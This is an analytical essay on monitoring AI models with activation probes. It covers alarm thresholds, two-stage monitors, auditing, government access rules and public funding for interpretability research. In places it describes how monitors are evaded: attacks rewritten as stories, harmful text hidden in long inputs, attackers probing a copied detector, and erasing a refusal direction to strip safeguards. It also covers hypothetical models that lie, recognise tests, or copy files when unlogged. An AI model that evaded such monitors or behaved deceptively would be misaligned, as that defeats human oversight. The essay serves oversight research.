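Deleting activations leaves nothing for an investigator to examine if someone complains a month later, or if researchers invent a better detector. The cheapest remedy is to store enough information to rerun the exchange, as the narrow legal duty suggested earlier would require. An investigator can then regenerate the activations, which take up 1.3 gigabytes for a 1,000-token exchange.

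### Where to set the alarm

Suppose that 1,000 of the service's 10 million daily exchanges are bad, and that a probe detects 95 per cent of them. The table shows the number of alarms at each false positive rate, and how many people it would take to check them if each check took five minutes and each person worked an eight-hour day.

| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Reviewers needed |
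|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% | about 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% | about 115 |
| 0.01% | 950 | 1,000 | 49% | about 20 |

A false positive rate of 1 per cent, which would look excellent in most research papers, produces about 100,900 alarms a day, of which fewer than one in a hundred are correct. The table is too optimistic, because a stricter threshold normally misses more of the bad exchanges. In one test described earlier, reducing the false positive rate from 2 to 1 per cent eliminated two-thirds of the detections. Confirming a false positive rate below 0.01 per cent would require testing about 30,000 harmless exchanges without a false alarm.

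Someone has to decide how many missed attacks to accept in order to avoid one false alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by treating false alarms on ordinary requests as ten times as serious as missed attacks, and 25 times as serious as false alarms on harmless questions about security. The probe they selected flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding requests and missed 8.6 per cent of short attacks. When they gave missed attacks a fifth of that weight, a probe of the same design flagged 0.2 per cent of the ordinary requests and missed 16.7 per cent of the attacks. A company loses customers through false alarms, while other people suffer most of the harm from a missed attack, so a regulator might reasonably choose different weights.

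Developers can reduce the trade-off by monitoring in two stages. Anthropic's probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a language model trained to recognise dangerous content. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting on 1 December 2025. The test was a shadow deployment, so the system did not affect the conversations it monitored. The probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. At a service with 10 million exchanges a day, the language model would check about 550,000 exchanges and the system would flag about 5,000.

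A false alarm from the probe therefore takes a little computing time instead of a reviewer's attention. The combination also works well because the two stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Google's researchers got similar benefits by sending only the uncertain cases, about 8 per cent, to a Gemini model, although their margins of error were wide.

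The 0.05 per cent figure doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed, so Anthropic also paid people to attack it. In about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, they found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. Google's results are a reason for caution, because its selected probe missed 42 per cent of attack requests that another model had rewritten as stories. That probe read only the request, whereas Anthropic's system also followed the answer as the model wrote it.

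### People to act on alarms

A misuse monitor can refuse a request automatically, and a mistaken refusal is usually only an annoyance. Deciding whether to stop an AI agent halfway through a bank payment takes more judgment. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) designed a monitor for such agents at the British bank Barclays. Just before each action, the monitor estimates whether the task calls for a software tool, such as a market data service, and how much harm the next tool use could do. The bank could then allow the action, send it to a person for review, or block it until someone approves.

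The monitor averages the activations from the last 32 tokens before the action and uses sparse autoencoders to convert them into features. Two linear probes, one for need and one for risk, then read these features. Tatsat and Shater tested the monitor on two models with published weights, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, using a public Nvidia collection of agent tasks. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, calls the monitor a "research setup", and the published tests did not involve Barclays' live service.

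The results are too weak for the monitor to control payments alone. On GPT-OSS, the first probe missed 267 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool and gave false alerts on 225 of the 966 that did not. The risk probe was 90 per cent accurate, but 89 per cent of the actions were low-risk, so a monitor that always output "low" would have been almost as accurate. The probe correctly rated 49 of the 69 high-risk actions and rated 17 of the other 20 as low-risk. The risk labels came from keywords.

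It is also unclear how much the first probe measures about the model. Its training labels recorded whether the task required a tool, not whether the model was about to use one. In a further test, GPT-OSS failed to use a tool on 34 per cent of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about three-quarters of those failures, but it also flagged about the same share of all steps that needed a tool. It may be recognising tasks that require a tool, whether or not the model is about to use one.

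Tatsat and Shater report that ordinary probes on raw activations were more accurate on these tasks, but they preferred sparse autoencoder features because a reviewer can see which ones contributed to an alarm. Some features would help the reviewer, such as one labelled "usernames, passwords, authentication" that influenced the risk score on Gemma, but others would not, such as "coordinates, measurements", one of the strongest signs on GPT-OSS that a task needed a tool.

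Reviewers may also have little time. On a second set of tasks, the models made their first mistake within the first two turns on average, so the software would have to pause the agent before anyone looked at the alarm. The reviewer then needs the authority to keep it paused and a procedure for deciding whether to do so. She can check an alarm about misuse by reading the conversation, but the text may not show whether a model was being deceptive, and she may have to rerun the episode under different conditions.

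### Testing again after every change

A probe learns a direction in one model's activations. Retraining the model may move that direction, and the old threshold may then miss more bad exchanges or flag more harmless ones. Tatsat and Shater warn that features may also change between versions of a model, which would make a reviewer's list of feature labels out of date.

A monitor can fail when people start using the model differently, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short requests and tested them on requests of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99 per cent of the attacks hidden in these long requests. If, for example, 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is −0.999, compared with −1 without the attack.

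Google's selected probe instead uses the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens, and missed only 3 per cent of the long attacks. But taking a maximum over a long text creates many more chances for error. One design that used the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long requests. Training a probe directly on long requests also worked, at 22 times the training cost.

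Before each release, a developer should run the monitor on labelled exchanges that its builders have never seen, and report detection and false positive rates separately for each kind of traffic. It should also keep the monitor's scores out of the model's training. A model rewarded for not triggering the monitor might learn to behave well, but it might instead learn to behave badly in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

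Existing laws would not reliably trigger such tests. Kwon and Casper point out that under the EU's rules developers judge which changes to a model are material, and that California and New York do not define which changes require a new disclosure between quarterly reports. A model that a company uses only internally may change continuously, with no release date to serve as a deadline. A monitoring rule would work better if it required a new test after any change to the weights, and also at fixed intervals because traffic changes too.

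### Who could do the monitoring?

Developers are in the best position to monitor live traffic, because they can run a probe on every exchange without sending anyone's data elsewhere. They also have the strongest reasons to set a lenient threshold, because false alarms annoy customers and a true alarm about the model itself could delay a release or require the company to report an incident.

An outside auditor is more independent but would normally see only a sample. She could be most useful by testing the developer's monitor with planted exchanges that she knows are bad. If the monitor flags 950 of 1,000, its detection rate for exchanges of that kind is probably between 93.5 and 96.5 per cent. She can run this test without seeing any activations, but would need them to find out why the monitor missed the other 50. The developer must not be able to recognise the planted exchanges. The auditor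 is also less independent if the developer pays her and can replace her.

Governments can compel disclosure, and they have information about threats that they can't share with companies. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware, May 2026) reported that all five leading American developers had agreed to give CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, access to models before release. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, mainly of risks from hacking and biological and chemical weapons. But CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and testing a model before release is different from monitoring it in use. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with medicine, where drug companies must give the regulator detailed plans and results before and during trials.

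In the most practical division of labour, developers would run the monitors, auditors would test them with planted cases, and governments would set minimum detection rates and receive reports of serious alarms. This arrangement would not cover models that a company uses only internally unless the law gave auditors access to those too.

### Letting outsiders compute without copying

Auditors who need activations can work with them without taking a copy of the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds, lets researchers send their own code to the computers that hold a model. The code might run 1,000 prompts, read the activations in layer 40 at the last token, apply a probe and return 1,000 scores. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) proposes this arrangement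 as an American standard for commercial models. David Bau directs NDIF, so he has an interest in its adoption.

Developers have reason to worry that the data the code sends back could reveal a model's weights. If a step in the model multiplies its input by an 8,192 by 8,192 table of weights, someone who records the inputs and outputs for 8,192 suitably varied tokens can, in principle, calculate every weight in the table. Bau and colleagues would let the model's owner monitor use and limit how much data researchers download. A 70-billion-weight model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With a limit of 100 megabytes a day, copying it would take 1,400 days, and even a cruder copy at half a byte per weight would take almost a year. A million two-byte probe scores take up only 2 megabytes, well within that limit.

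NDIF has mainly hosted models whose weights anyone can already download, which is an easier case than a commercial model whose weights are secret. In 2025, Bau and colleagues complained that research on reasoning models depended on China's DeepSeek R1 because American companies gave no comparable access. OpenAI has since published the weights of GPT-OSS, but the leading American models are still closed.

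An auditor also needs to be sure that the model she examines is the one customers use. The developer could give her a cryptographic fingerprint of the deployed weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. She could then check that her copy matches it, but confirming that the public servers run the same copy would require inspecting them or using specialised hardware.

### The American framework for access before release

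President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asks developers to let the government examine certain advanced models before release. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), the government gets up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it, down from 90 in an earlier plan. Classified tests of hacking abilities help determine which models the framework covers, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) notes that officials cannot use the framework to create compulsory licensing or approval.

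The order promises participants confidentiality and protection against cyberattacks, untrustworthy insiders and loss of intellectual property. Mondaq reports that the order left the details, including the safeguards for weights and trade secrets, to later work. An official said in August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what was still unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether participating developers may also share models with foreign governments.

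The promise to protect weights suggests that some examiners might receive them, but it is unclear from public information whether examiners may record activations. Thirty days would be enough for officials to try existing probes on a new model or test the developer's own monitor, but would not let them monitor the model once people start using it.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Developers may object that examiners would learn how a model works and tell a competitor. An arrangement like NDIF's addresses much of this concern by letting examiners take away scores instead of activations, and the law can penalise disclosure.

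Examiners need to keep their tests secret too, which is why the European Commission can make a developer switch off logs that would reveal them. But Bau and colleagues rely on the owner's monitoring to prevent theft of the weights. A third party that both sides trust could run the computers and keep the logs, but this would create another target for thieves.

Security is the strongest objection to giving outsiders the weights, because each additional copy could be stolen. The objection is much weaker when outsiders run their code on the developer's own machines under a download limit, provided the code cannot read the weights directly or reach other systems. Details of the monitor also need protection, because an attacker with a copy of a probe can test requests against it until one gets through.

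Privacy is at risk even if a company stores only activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles partly by having them predict nearby words from activations, so stored activations may reveal much of what users wrote. Running a probe, keeping only its score and deleting the activations is less intrusive than having a person read conversations. But someone still has to read the exchanges that the probe flags. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the service in the earlier example would expose about 100,000 harmless exchanges to reviewers every day, and at 0.01 per cent about 1,000.

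If a government received the activations from live traffic, it could learn what its citizens ask chatbots, including questions about their health or politics. Officials can avoid this by testing monitors on conversations they have written themselves, and by requiring a court order before they see a real user's conversations.

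## Which governments fund interpretability research, and what do they ask for?

The United States has funded this research for longer than most countries, largely from defence and intelligence budgets. Britain's main programme deals with deception more directly than the others do, while the EU and China mostly fund explainable AI within broader research schemes. Most grants with published amounts are between about $100,000 and $8 million. Some funders want explanations that help users, while others want proof of what caused a model's behaviour or progress on open theoretical problems.

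### DARPA's first programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, ran a programme called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. It supported eleven teams that built explainable systems and a separate group that studied the psychology of explanation. Oregon State University's team received $6.5 million. Each team had to deliver a model that could explain its decisions and an interface where users could read the explanations. Some teams built tools for analysts who sort through images and video, and others worked on autonomous systems that a person has to supervise.

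DARPA judged the results mainly by whether users could predict what the system would do next, performed their task better, and trusted the system only when that trust was warranted. About 12,700 people took part in the teams' experiments, most of them online.

A 2021 retrospective by David Gunning, one of the programme's managers, and three colleagues concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. Users preferred systems that explained themselves, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were more helpful when the system was wrong, and complicated ones could get in the user's way. Although DARPA had initially assumed that more accurate models are harder to explain, some teams found that training a model to produce explanations made it more accurate, apparently because the explanations gave it extra information to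 learn from.

These findings are mostly about users, who can benefit from an explanation even when it misdescribes the model. The systems were also much smaller than today's language models, and many classified images or played games. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which overlapped with this one, set a stricter test by scoring detectors against backdoors that the testers had planted.

### American plans and how they become budgets

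The Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) gives explainability a small place. It covers explainability, alongside privacy and fairness, under one of its nine strategies, on ethical, legal and social implications. It also calls for techniques to explain and interpret the outputs of large general-purpose models.

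The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* devoted a section to interpretability, control and robustness. The Biden administration had presented explainability largely as a matter of rights and trust. The Trump administration instead argued that the armed forces cannot make full use of systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. It recommended a DARPA programme on all three subjects, a place for them in the next national research plan, and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, but the section contains no budget.

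*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, describes how a research priority usually gets funded. The White House names the priority in its research plan, and its budget office tells agencies to align their requests with it. The agencies then ask Congress for money, and they can offer grants only after Congress has appropriated it. The White House memorandum on research priorities for fiscal year 2027, issued in September 2025, was part of the budget office's step. It put AI near the top of the list for agencies preparing their requests, but it could not allocate money.

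DARPA has more freedom than most agencies to start a programme within its existing budget, which may be why its part of the Action Plan moved first. It also funds a related programme, CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning so that a system's conclusions come with a logical proof (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). DARPA objects that companies usually attach reasoning tools to a language model afterwards, which gives only weak assurance. CLARA's approach is similar to Cynthia Rudin's advice to build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

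The Defense Department has awarded a five-year, $7.5 million grant to a similar project called SOLIR, led by Rutgers University. The researchers will combine learning from data with explicit rules, release open-source software and test it on applications such as autonomous systems and emergency response (Ventsias, 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*). If either project succeeds, it will produce new kinds of system that people can follow, but it will not explain the language models already in use.

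### What AI Forge asks for

AI Forge, the programme that the Action Plan called for, is a joint effort of DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI. It began in January 2026 with a workshop of eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of research problems, and DARPA published it on 1 June and invited universities to work on them. The launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), justifies public funding by arguing that companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial use.

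DARPA's *AI Forge* report sets out fifteen challenges, five of them under interpretability, which it defines as "making the behavior, decisions, and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans". That definition covers much more than research on weights and activations, and some of the challenges do not involve looking inside a model.

DARPA's challenge on causes is the one closest to measuring internal states. The agency complains that many current methods offer only correlations, such as "this feature mattered". It wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision, how they behave under stress and how they change while the system is running, so that an operator can predict what the model will do.

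Suppose a model ranks aircraft maintenance reports by urgency and puts a serious fault near the bottom. If a researcher finds that a feature labelled "routine inspection" was active and says that it mattered, her claim is hard to disprove. She could instead predict that suppressing the feature in 200 other reports that the model ranked too low will move at least 150 of them up, and that suppressing a random feature of the same strength will move fewer than 20. If suppressing her feature moves only 30, she is wrong. DARPA is right to insist on predictions like this, because in Munigety's results on GPT-2 the features that looked most important often had little effect.

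Another challenge deliberately rules out access to a model's internals. It concerns failures that develop over many steps, where the root cause may be an early interaction or a slow drift in behaviour. Researchers have to find the cause, support their diagnosis with evidence that others can test, and keep records good enough to assign responsibility. The resulting methods would suit an agency that rents a model through an API, and would help divide fault among the companies behind an AI agent.

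For agents, DARPA also wants researchers to trace how a system forms goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory. When a monitor detects odd behaviour, the researchers' tools should generate testable hypotheses about its origin, perhaps by recognising the "fingerprint" of a known kind of failure or by linking the behaviour to a particular part of the agent's training. DARPA also aims to reconstruct an agent's internal state, but researchers need something to check the reconstruction against, a difficulty that also arises in tests of lie detectors.

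Experts cannot explain every output by hand, but software that writes explanations may produce fluent accounts that do not match what the model did, and people may believe them. The natural language autoencoders described earlier have this weakness. DARPA recognises the danger in its challenge on automation and wants continuous verification alongside automation. It also wants explanations suited to each user's job and methods that work on images, sound and other sensor data as well as text.

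The remaining interpretability challenge is about checking scientific work by AI systems that know more than their human examiners. It calls for packages of evidence that let others trace and reproduce a result, which has more to do with checking results than with explaining models. Some of the work most relevant to monitoring comes under AI control instead, where DARPA wants ways to correct a running agent, including by steering its activations.

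### Money, rules and progress so far

In a request for information, copied on a procurement website, DARPA estimated that each project would cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more for up to a year's work, and it expected to make several awards. Marge (2026), who manages the programme, gave the same range in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. Neither document includes a total budget. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform. The cap excludes computing, so teams request cloud services and access to models separately.

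A university can submit only one five-page proposal per round, on one challenge. A governing council picks the proposals that go forward to a pitch day and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the contracts. After twelve months, each team demonstrates its results to the council. Only American universities and military academies may lead a project, and only citizens or permanent residents may head a team.

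National laboratories and federally funded research centres cannot take part, even as subcontractors. This rule excludes Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, whose researchers ran the interpretability experiments in TrojAI.

DARPA wants methods tested on "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks", but it has not published target scores for interpretability, and the first-round rules don't describe a hidden test like TrojAI's. A demonstration to a council is much easier to pass than a test on models the team has never seen. Twelve months is also short, given that TrojAI researchers needed years to learn that detectors often failed outside the conditions they were built for. In one year, a team could show that a method predicts a model's behaviour in one setting, but would have little time to find out where it stops working.

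DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to its request for information, so universities are interested. The platform listed 129 institutions, from Yale to Dakota State, but did not yet show any active projects or published results. GovSignals' *AI Forge* page says the first round has closed, but none of these pages lists any winners.

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. The agenda for the second round, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges instead of fifteen. The two under interpretability are predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them. Checking scientific results has moved to a new heading, AI assurance. Automated explanation and agent tracing no longer have their own challenges, although a team could presumably pursue either under the new ones. The schedule for the next round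 was due on 23 October.

The narrower agenda is an improvement because researchers can determine whether a tool gave warning before a failure without having to settle what the agent believed. Suppose a team tests its warning system on 100 agent runs that end in failure and 900 that do not. The team can report how many failures the system flagged, how many steps in advance, and how often it flagged a run that went well.

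The second agenda also uses a new name for one of the partners, CAISI, which according to NIST has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change fits an executive order that renames AI "super intelligence" across the federal government. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA hurrying to obey the order.

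### Britain's Alignment Project

The British government launched the Alignment Project, led by AISI, in July 2025 with £15 million. Its funders include British and Canadian public bodies, philanthropies and AI companies such as Anthropic. Grants are up to about £1 million, and Amazon's cloud division contributes computing. In February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the government put the total at £27 million and announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries. Interpretability receives only a share of this funding, which covers subjects ranging from cryptography to economics.

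AISI lists research questions instead of setting requirements for a product. Many of its interpretability questions concern lying. One is whether models have "universal lying mechanisms", internal steps they cannot avoid when they deceive someone. If they do, researchers could find these steps in harmless lies and watch for them in dangerous ones. If not, each kind of lie may need its own detector, and an examiner would have to guess in advance which kind to look for. Probes have failed on unfamiliar lies, which makes it more plausible that simple linear methods cannot find a universal mechanism, but one that those methods miss could still exist.

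AISI also wants to know how training a model against a lie detector affects the detector. Developers might do this deliberately, to make the model honest, or accidentally, because the detector's results leak into the training. AISI suggests combining detectors with interrogation. An interrogator can ask about a specific claim while a probe reads the model's activations, so the probe might detect a lie even when the reply is convincing. It also suggests that training a model to keep a secret may leave traces that make the secret easier to find by examining the model's internal states.

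Some of the questions concern models that are not yet in ordinary use. If a model did most of its reasoning in activations without writing it down, labelling features by the words on which they are active and reading the model's chain of thought would both stop working. A very capable model might also use concepts that no person has. AISI proposes practising on systems that are already superhuman in a narrow field, such as chess programs, to see whether anyone can understand their features.

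The most unusual problem on the list is "eliciting bad contexts". A model might behave well in every test but copy confidential files if it saw evidence that nobody was keeping logs, a situation testers may never think of. AISI asks whether the model already contains the information needed to construct that situation, so that researchers could work backwards from its activations to an input that would trigger the behaviour. Developers could then train the model on such inputs before release. The search resembles TrojAI's reconstruction of triggers, but the inputs would be whole situations instead of short phrases, and TrojAI's results on language models suggest that this will be hard.

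A related idea might help with models that recognise tests. Researchers could rewrite a test question so that its content stays the same but the features that track "this is a test" become less active. Steering could make those features less active too, but a rewritten question is an ordinary input, so the model's response to it is better evidence of what the model would do in use. The method depends on having identified the right features.

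AISI does not set target scores for these questions. That makes sense for basic research, where proving that no universal mechanism exists would be as valuable as finding one. It also means the public will have to judge the project largely by its papers.

### The European Union, China and other countries

The EU funds interpretability research through general research schemes. In 2019, Fosca Giannotti, an Italian computer scientist, began a five-year European Research Council grant of about €2.5 million to develop methods of explaining automated decisions. Much of that work treats the model as a black box and builds explanations for the people affected, so it is more useful for the right to an explanation than for monitoring internal states. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, held a call in 2024 for "explainable and robust AI" that included generative models. The EU has the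 strongest legal power to inspect a model's activations, but no programme as focused as the British or American ones on what inspectors should do with them.

The National Natural Science Foundation of China runs a major research plan on "explainable and generalisable" AI methods. The plan describes deep learning as fragile, hard to explain and too dependent on large amounts of data. Smaller projects receive about 800,000 yuan (some $110,000) over three years, and larger ones about 3 million yuan over four. Applicants can work on the mathematical principles of neural networks, on new methods or on uses in science. The plan aims to improve AI, partly by making it easier to explain. Little in it resembles the British interest in models that deceive their developers.

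South Korea began a national project on explainable AI in 2017, the same year DARPA began its own. Japan's science and technology agency has funded research on "trusted quality AI systems" since 2020, and Singapore has put S$50 million into a centre for digital trust that now hosts its AI safety institute. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its own AI safety institute, which also contributes to the Alignment Project. Interpretability is one of many topics in each of these programmes, and none has described its research problems in as much detail as AI Forge or AISI.

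### The case for public money

Caleb Watney, who runs the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, told Congress in 2023 that the case for federal funding rests on a market failure. In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) argued that the kind of research companies choose matters as well as the amount they spend. A company gains more from a new product than from a general understanding of how models decide things, which benefits everyone, including competitors who did not pay for it. He wanted an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project to map the inner workings of advanced models.

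The comparison is useful mainly for showing scale. The genome project was expected to cost about $3 billion, enough to fund 2,000 AI Forge projects at the first round's cap. But it had a clear endpoint, a sequence of about three billion letters that other laboratories could check, and the human genome didn't change during the work. Nobody has defined what a complete map of a language model would contain, and developers replace their models every few months.

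The Federation of American Scientists stresses timing. Its memo cites an estimate by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that understanding models reliably could take five to ten years, and a forecast that AI could match people at most tasks as early as 2027. If AI reaches that level before it is well understood, the government will have to choose between relying on systems it does not understand and holding back while others go ahead. The memo also repeats a national commission's 2021 warning that leaders will not adopt unpredictable AI systems and Congress will not fund them. Governments and companies have since adopted opaque models very quickly, which undercuts that part of the argument.

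The memo proposes grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy. Under a promise to buy, the government might offer $50 million for the first tool that finds 90 per cent of planted backdoors in large language models while wrongly flagging no more than 1 per cent of clean ones, in tests on hidden models. It would pay nothing if no tool met that standard. Such an offer works only if someone can specify the test, as with backdoors.

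The memo would also have agencies favour interpretable systems when they buy AI, by counting opacity as a cost. If an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one $11 million, an agency that adds $2 million to the first price for the risk of not understanding the system would choose the second. By the memo's own account, this requires a ranking of systems by interpretability, which nobody has. Until one exists, the preference would mostly reward companies for publishing attractive research.

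Bau and colleagues make a more commercial case. They compare interpretability to biochemistry, which let drug companies design medicines instead of guessing, and predict that the companies that make AI understandable will dominate the industry. They ask the government for sustained funding, a standards group at NIST and computing reserved for interpretability research. Their best evidence is a study in which researchers extracted new ideas from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and taught them to grandmasters, one of whom later became world champion. Two of Bau's co-authors founded a company and a nonprofit that build interpretability tools, so they, like Bau, would gain from more public spending.

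### Three objections

Companies already lead the field, with the largest models, the computing power and many of the best-known researchers. Anthropic developed the attribution graphs described earlier, and Google and Anthropic have built the monitors that work at scale. A university team with $1.5 million will not outspend them, and DARPA tacitly accepts this by relying on companies for models.

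Public bodies have done some work that companies had less reason to do. AISI's researchers found an apparent coding mistake behind the best-known result on lie detection, and NIST's tests on hidden models showed that some detectors did not generalise. Companies do publish unwelcome findings about their own methods. Google DeepMind's researchers, for example, reported that deception detectors are difficult to test. But regulators cannot count on companies to do so. The case for public funding is therefore strongest for replication, reference models and hidden tests, and weaker for inventing new kinds of autoencoder.

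AI Forge only partly follows this logic. On its page, DARPA invites companies to use the programme to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for later AI systems, and companies helped to choose the problems. Their advice is valuable because they know where their models fail, but they also have an interest in tests that their models will pass. The programme would be more convincing if people with no stake in the results wrote the final tests.

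A second complaint is that governments announce priorities and then fail to pay for them. In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, the Federation of American Scientists welcomed the section on interpretability but warned that the plan would "remain aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines". The Federation pointed to deep cuts in the budgets and staff of the agencies that would have to carry out the plan. AI Forge partly answers this complaint by offering money for projects. But ten months passed between the Action Plan and the first request to universities, and the sums are modest. Five projects at the cap would cost $7.5 million, no more than the single grant for SOLIR.

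The most uncomfortable objection is that understanding models may help people build more powerful ones. Advocates often say so. Bau and colleagues give it as a reason to fund the research, and DARPA hopes that its causal tools will also extract new scientific ideas from models. DARPA's earlier programme found that training for explanations could improve accuracy. In 2022, Daniel Fu and colleagues designed a language model architecture called H3, partly by testing whether it could perform a simple copying operation that interpretability researchers at Anthropic had found inside existing models.

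Interpretability can also help people remove safeguards. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that erasing a single direction from the activations of thirteen open chat models largely stopped them refusing harmful requests. The same technique is useful to AISI, which wants to switch off refusals when it tests how much a model knows about weapons.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without public funding. Companies spend far more on making models capable than any government spends on explaining them, so a public grant probably has very little effect on the pace of capabilities progress. It could make a larger difference to monitoring, where there is less money. This defence of public funding is stronger for projects that test detectors than for those that study how to make training more efficient or extract a model's hidden knowledge, so a funder worried about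 capabilities can choose projects on that basis.

It can also choose what to publish. AI Forge expects teams to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, which lets other researchers check a method and companies adopt it. Releasing a general technique is usually worth the risk, but releasing a finished monitor may not be, since attackers could practise on a copy. If the government agreed to an exception, a team could publish the method and the error rates while keeping the trained detector and its examples private.

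### The main programmes compared

The sums below are not directly comparable, because some describe a single grant and others a whole programme.

| Programme | Who pays | Money | What researchers deliver | How funders judge success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI, 2017–2021 | DARPA | $6.5 million for one of the eleven teams | Models that explain their decisions, with an interface for users | Experiments on users' understanding, performance and trust |
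| AI Forge, from 2026 | DARPA, the NSF and other American agencies | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round, plus computing | Methods that predict failures and establish their causes, normally as open-source software | A demonstration to the governing council after twelve months; no published target scores |
| SOLIR, from 2026 | US Defense Department | $7.5 million over five years | Theory and open-source software that combine learning with explicit rules | Trials on applications such as autonomous systems and emergency response |
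| Alignment Project, from 2025 | British and Canadian public bodies, companies and philanthropies | £27 million for all subjects | Answers to open problems, including lie detection and the search for bad contexts | Progress on the listed problems; no target scores |
| European Research Council grant, from 2019 | EU | About €2.5 million over five years | Methods for explaining automated decisions to the people affected | Expert review of the proposal, then published research |
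| Explainable and generalisable AI plan | National Natural Science Foundation of China | About 800,000 or 3 million yuan per project | Theory of neural networks, new methods and scientific applications | Expert review of proposals and results |

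## Where does interpretability fit in national measurement programmes?

A regulator needs to know whether a probe score of 0.8 from one laboratory means the same as 0.8 from another. For physical quantities, national metrology institutes make such comparisons possible. A hospital in Leeds and one in Boston can give patients the same dose of radiation because calibrations link their instruments to national standards, which the institutes check against each other. According to NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, each country has one such institute.

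NPL argues that the institutes are well placed to help with AI because they already work together across borders and are independent of the companies whose systems need testing. It also acknowledges that their thoroughness makes them slow, that they have far less money and staff than large technology companies, and that most lack expertise in AI's social effects. NPL thinks they should develop methods and standards and leave the continuing certification of AI products to others.

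Governments also have an economic motive, since they expect businesses that trust the tests to adopt AI faster. The White House's AI Action Plan makes over 90 recommendations, and more than 25 of them name NIST, according to a NIST overview (2026).

In its paper, NPL describes the lack of transparency in AI decisions as part of a major open question about trust. But its list of challenges that metrology can address covers uncertainty, data quality, bias and innovation, and omits opacity.

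### One question in 21

CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, has published a list of 21 open questions about measuring AI. Keller, Steed and Bergman begin *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* with the complaint that evaluators often do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. Most of their questions are about benchmarks, uncertainty, reporting and real-world effects, but one is how and when "model reasoning and hidden activations" can make measurements more reliable than outputs alone. It is listed under new measuring instruments, beside a question about using AI systems to test other AI systems.

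The question rightly makes outputs the baseline that activations have to improve on. Researchers could answer it by giving two teams the same reference models, letting only one team see the activations, and counting how often each team was right. Goyal, Cen and Ho's experiments with small classifiers suggest that the answer will depend on what the evaluator wants to find out. NIST has experience with this sort of testing from running the trials of backdoor detectors in TrojAI.

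The stated focus of NIST's main guidance for evaluators, a draft called AI 800-2, is what a model does and does not include measuring its internal state. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers tests that software runs and scores without a person judging each answer. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, quotes the draft's introduction, which states a focus on capabilities and adds that many of the practices also suit "other behavioral properties of models".

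Much of the advice would still improve research on probes. In *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, Smith (2026) reports that evaluators should write down what they want to measure, record whether a benchmark measures it directly or only by proxy, state the uncertainty, and claim no more than the test supports. By that standard, researchers who trained a probe on lies a model was prompted to tell would have to call the probe a proxy when using it to detect other lies.

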